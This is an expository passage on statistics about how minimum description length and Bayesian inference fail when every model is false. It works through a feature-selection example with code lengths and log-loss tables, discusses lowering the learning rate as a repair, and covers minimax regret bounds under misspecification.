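Rissanen wanted a method that would make sense without a true model. Grünwald calls it "a bit ironic" that MDL generally works well when one of the distributions is true and sometimes fails when none is. Grünwald and John Langford constructed the first clear example of such a failure, with an infinite list of models that are all false, though one is the best by several measures. Grünwald and Roos report that MDL still tends to select a worse model however large the sample becomes, and that Bayesian inference can fail in the same way.

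A simplified example of this kind shows the mechanism. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label from an endless list of yes-or-no features, numbered from 0. A fair coin decides each label. Feature 0 agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The other features all agree with the label in easy cases, which make up 60% of the total, and in hard cases each is an independent toss of a fair coin. Each of these other features therefore disagrees with the label in 20% of cases.

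Each feature has a model class in which the label differs from that feature with some unknown probability θ, independently in each case. Feature 0 is clearly the best single predictor. After 1,000 cases it has been wrong about 100 times, and the total code length is 476 bits, made up of 469 to encode the labels with it, 5 for COMP and 2 to name the feature.

But among infinitely many features, some will by chance have agreed with the label in all 400 or so hard cases. The first is likely to be around number 2^400. Rissanen's code for whole numbers takes about 416 bits to name it, and COMP again adds 5. The fit takes no bits because this feature has made no errors, so the total is about 421 bits. MDL selects this feature, which will be wrong in 20% of future cases. More data do not help, because the advantage of the first error-free feature over feature 0 grows by about 0.07 bits with every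 case.

Nobody could search through 2^400 features, and Grünwald and Roos describe the models in the original example as quite artificial. But Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same failure in a more natural setting, linear regression. With a finite list of models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in regressions on some real data sets.

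The proofs of consistency do not apply here because they rely on the earlier bound on how often another code can compress the data better than the code of the true distribution. That bound does not apply to feature 0 with θ = 0.1, which is only the closest distribution to the source. The source combines the features. The other features reveal the label in easy cases, and only feature 0 is useful in hard cases.

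### Low log loss with many errors

MDL selects a single feature, whereas a Bayesian mixture spreads its weight over all of them. After many cases, nearly all the mixture's weight lies on features that have been right so far. These features agree in easy cases, so the mixture predicts the label correctly and with confidence, but they split about evenly in hard cases, so its forecast is close to 1/2. The table compares the results on new cases after the first 1,000. Adding a half to each count gives the estimate of the selected feature's error rate.

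| Forecaster | Log loss per new case (bits) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 with θ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Feature selected by MDL, with its estimated error rate | 2.2 | 20% |
| Mixture over all features | about 0.40 | 20% |
| The source's own probabilities | 0.19 | 4% |

The mixture has a lower log loss than feature 0 but makes twice as many errors. Feature 0 gives every prediction the same confidence, so it incurs some loss in every case and 3.3 bits for each error. The mixture incurs almost no loss in easy cases and one bit in each hard case. Distinguishing easy cases from hard ones lowers its log loss but does not change its error count. Because its total log loss is lower than feature 0's, its regret against that feature is negative. A regret bound for log loss can therefore hold by a wide margin even when a better classifier is on the list.

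The selected feature does badly on both measures. It has no past errors, so its estimated error rate is about 0.05%, and each new error adds about 11 bits of loss. A forecaster who gave every label a probability of one half would lose only one bit per case.

### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen propose repairing Bayesian methods by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1. This multiplies every log loss by η but leaves the lengths of the models' names unchanged, so halving the learning rate has the same effect on the choice of a model as doubling the length of each model's name.

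In the example, a learning rate of 1/2 reduces the total for feature 0 to about 235 bits, if we ignore the small terms. The feature with no errors still needs more than 400 bits, because its fit term was already zero. Some features with shorter names and a few errors now need fewer bits than that, but the best of them still needs about 310. Feature 0 therefore has the shortest code, and its advantage grows with the sample size. A learning rate of 0.9 would be too high, because feature 0 would need about 422 bits for the fit alone.

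The investigator does not know how low the rate must be, and Grünwald and Roos note that standard MDL and Bayesian methods cannot learn it from the data. A separate procedure called Safe Bayes is able to do so. A lower rate also slows learning when the models are right, since at η = 1/2 it takes twice as many observations to outweigh the same difference in the length of the names. The weighted total is also no longer the length of a code for the data, so the repair gives up the principle that the shortest code should be preferred, at least in the form that motivated MDL.

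If the aim is to make few errors, one can also make the log loss depend on the number of errors. Grünwald and Mehta do this by assigning each classifier a density that falls exponentially with its loss, so that its log loss rises linearly with the number of errors. A classifier can then no longer lower its log loss by being confident in the right places. Their convergence results cover this case even when none of the resulting distributions is true.

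### Regret when the source lies outside the class

The result by Vituri and Feder mentioned earlier, from May 2026, is more favourable because it concerns a different question. It compares a forecaster's expected log loss with that of the hypothesis closest to the source. The minimax regret is the largest value, over all probability weightings of the sources, of

(information that the data give about the source) − (average distance from the source to the closest hypothesis).

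The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A source far from every hypothesis reduces this difference, because the best hypothesis also predicts it badly and the forecaster is therefore compared with a weaker standard. The weighting that gives the largest value therefore concentrates on sources in or near the hypothesis class. In an extreme case, some sources produce symbols to which every hypothesis assigns zero probability. The best hypothesis then has an infinite loss, and adding such sources does not raise the minimax regret.

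Vituri and Feder cite a theorem by Feder and Yury Polyanskiy on predicting a whole sequence. The theorem places the minimax regret between its value for sources in the hypothesis class and its value for sources in a slightly enlarged class, up to a term that vanishes as n grows. Vituri and Feder prove similar bounds for a learner who receives a fixed set of examples and predicts one more outcome.

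The bounds are useful only if enlarging the class slightly makes little difference to the regret. In a counterexample from Feder and Polyanskiy, each observation is an infinite list of noisy measurements. The hypotheses allow only the first measurement to have a nonzero mean, while the sources allow every measurement to have one, within limits that halve from one measurement to the next. The regret grows like log n for sources inside the hypothesis class, but like the square of log n for any enlargement, however small, so the bounds no longer show that misspecification is harmless.

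Even where the bounds are tight, they apply to the total log loss of a forecaster who can mix distributions, including ones outside the hypothesis class. They do not apply to the choice of a single model or the number of errors.
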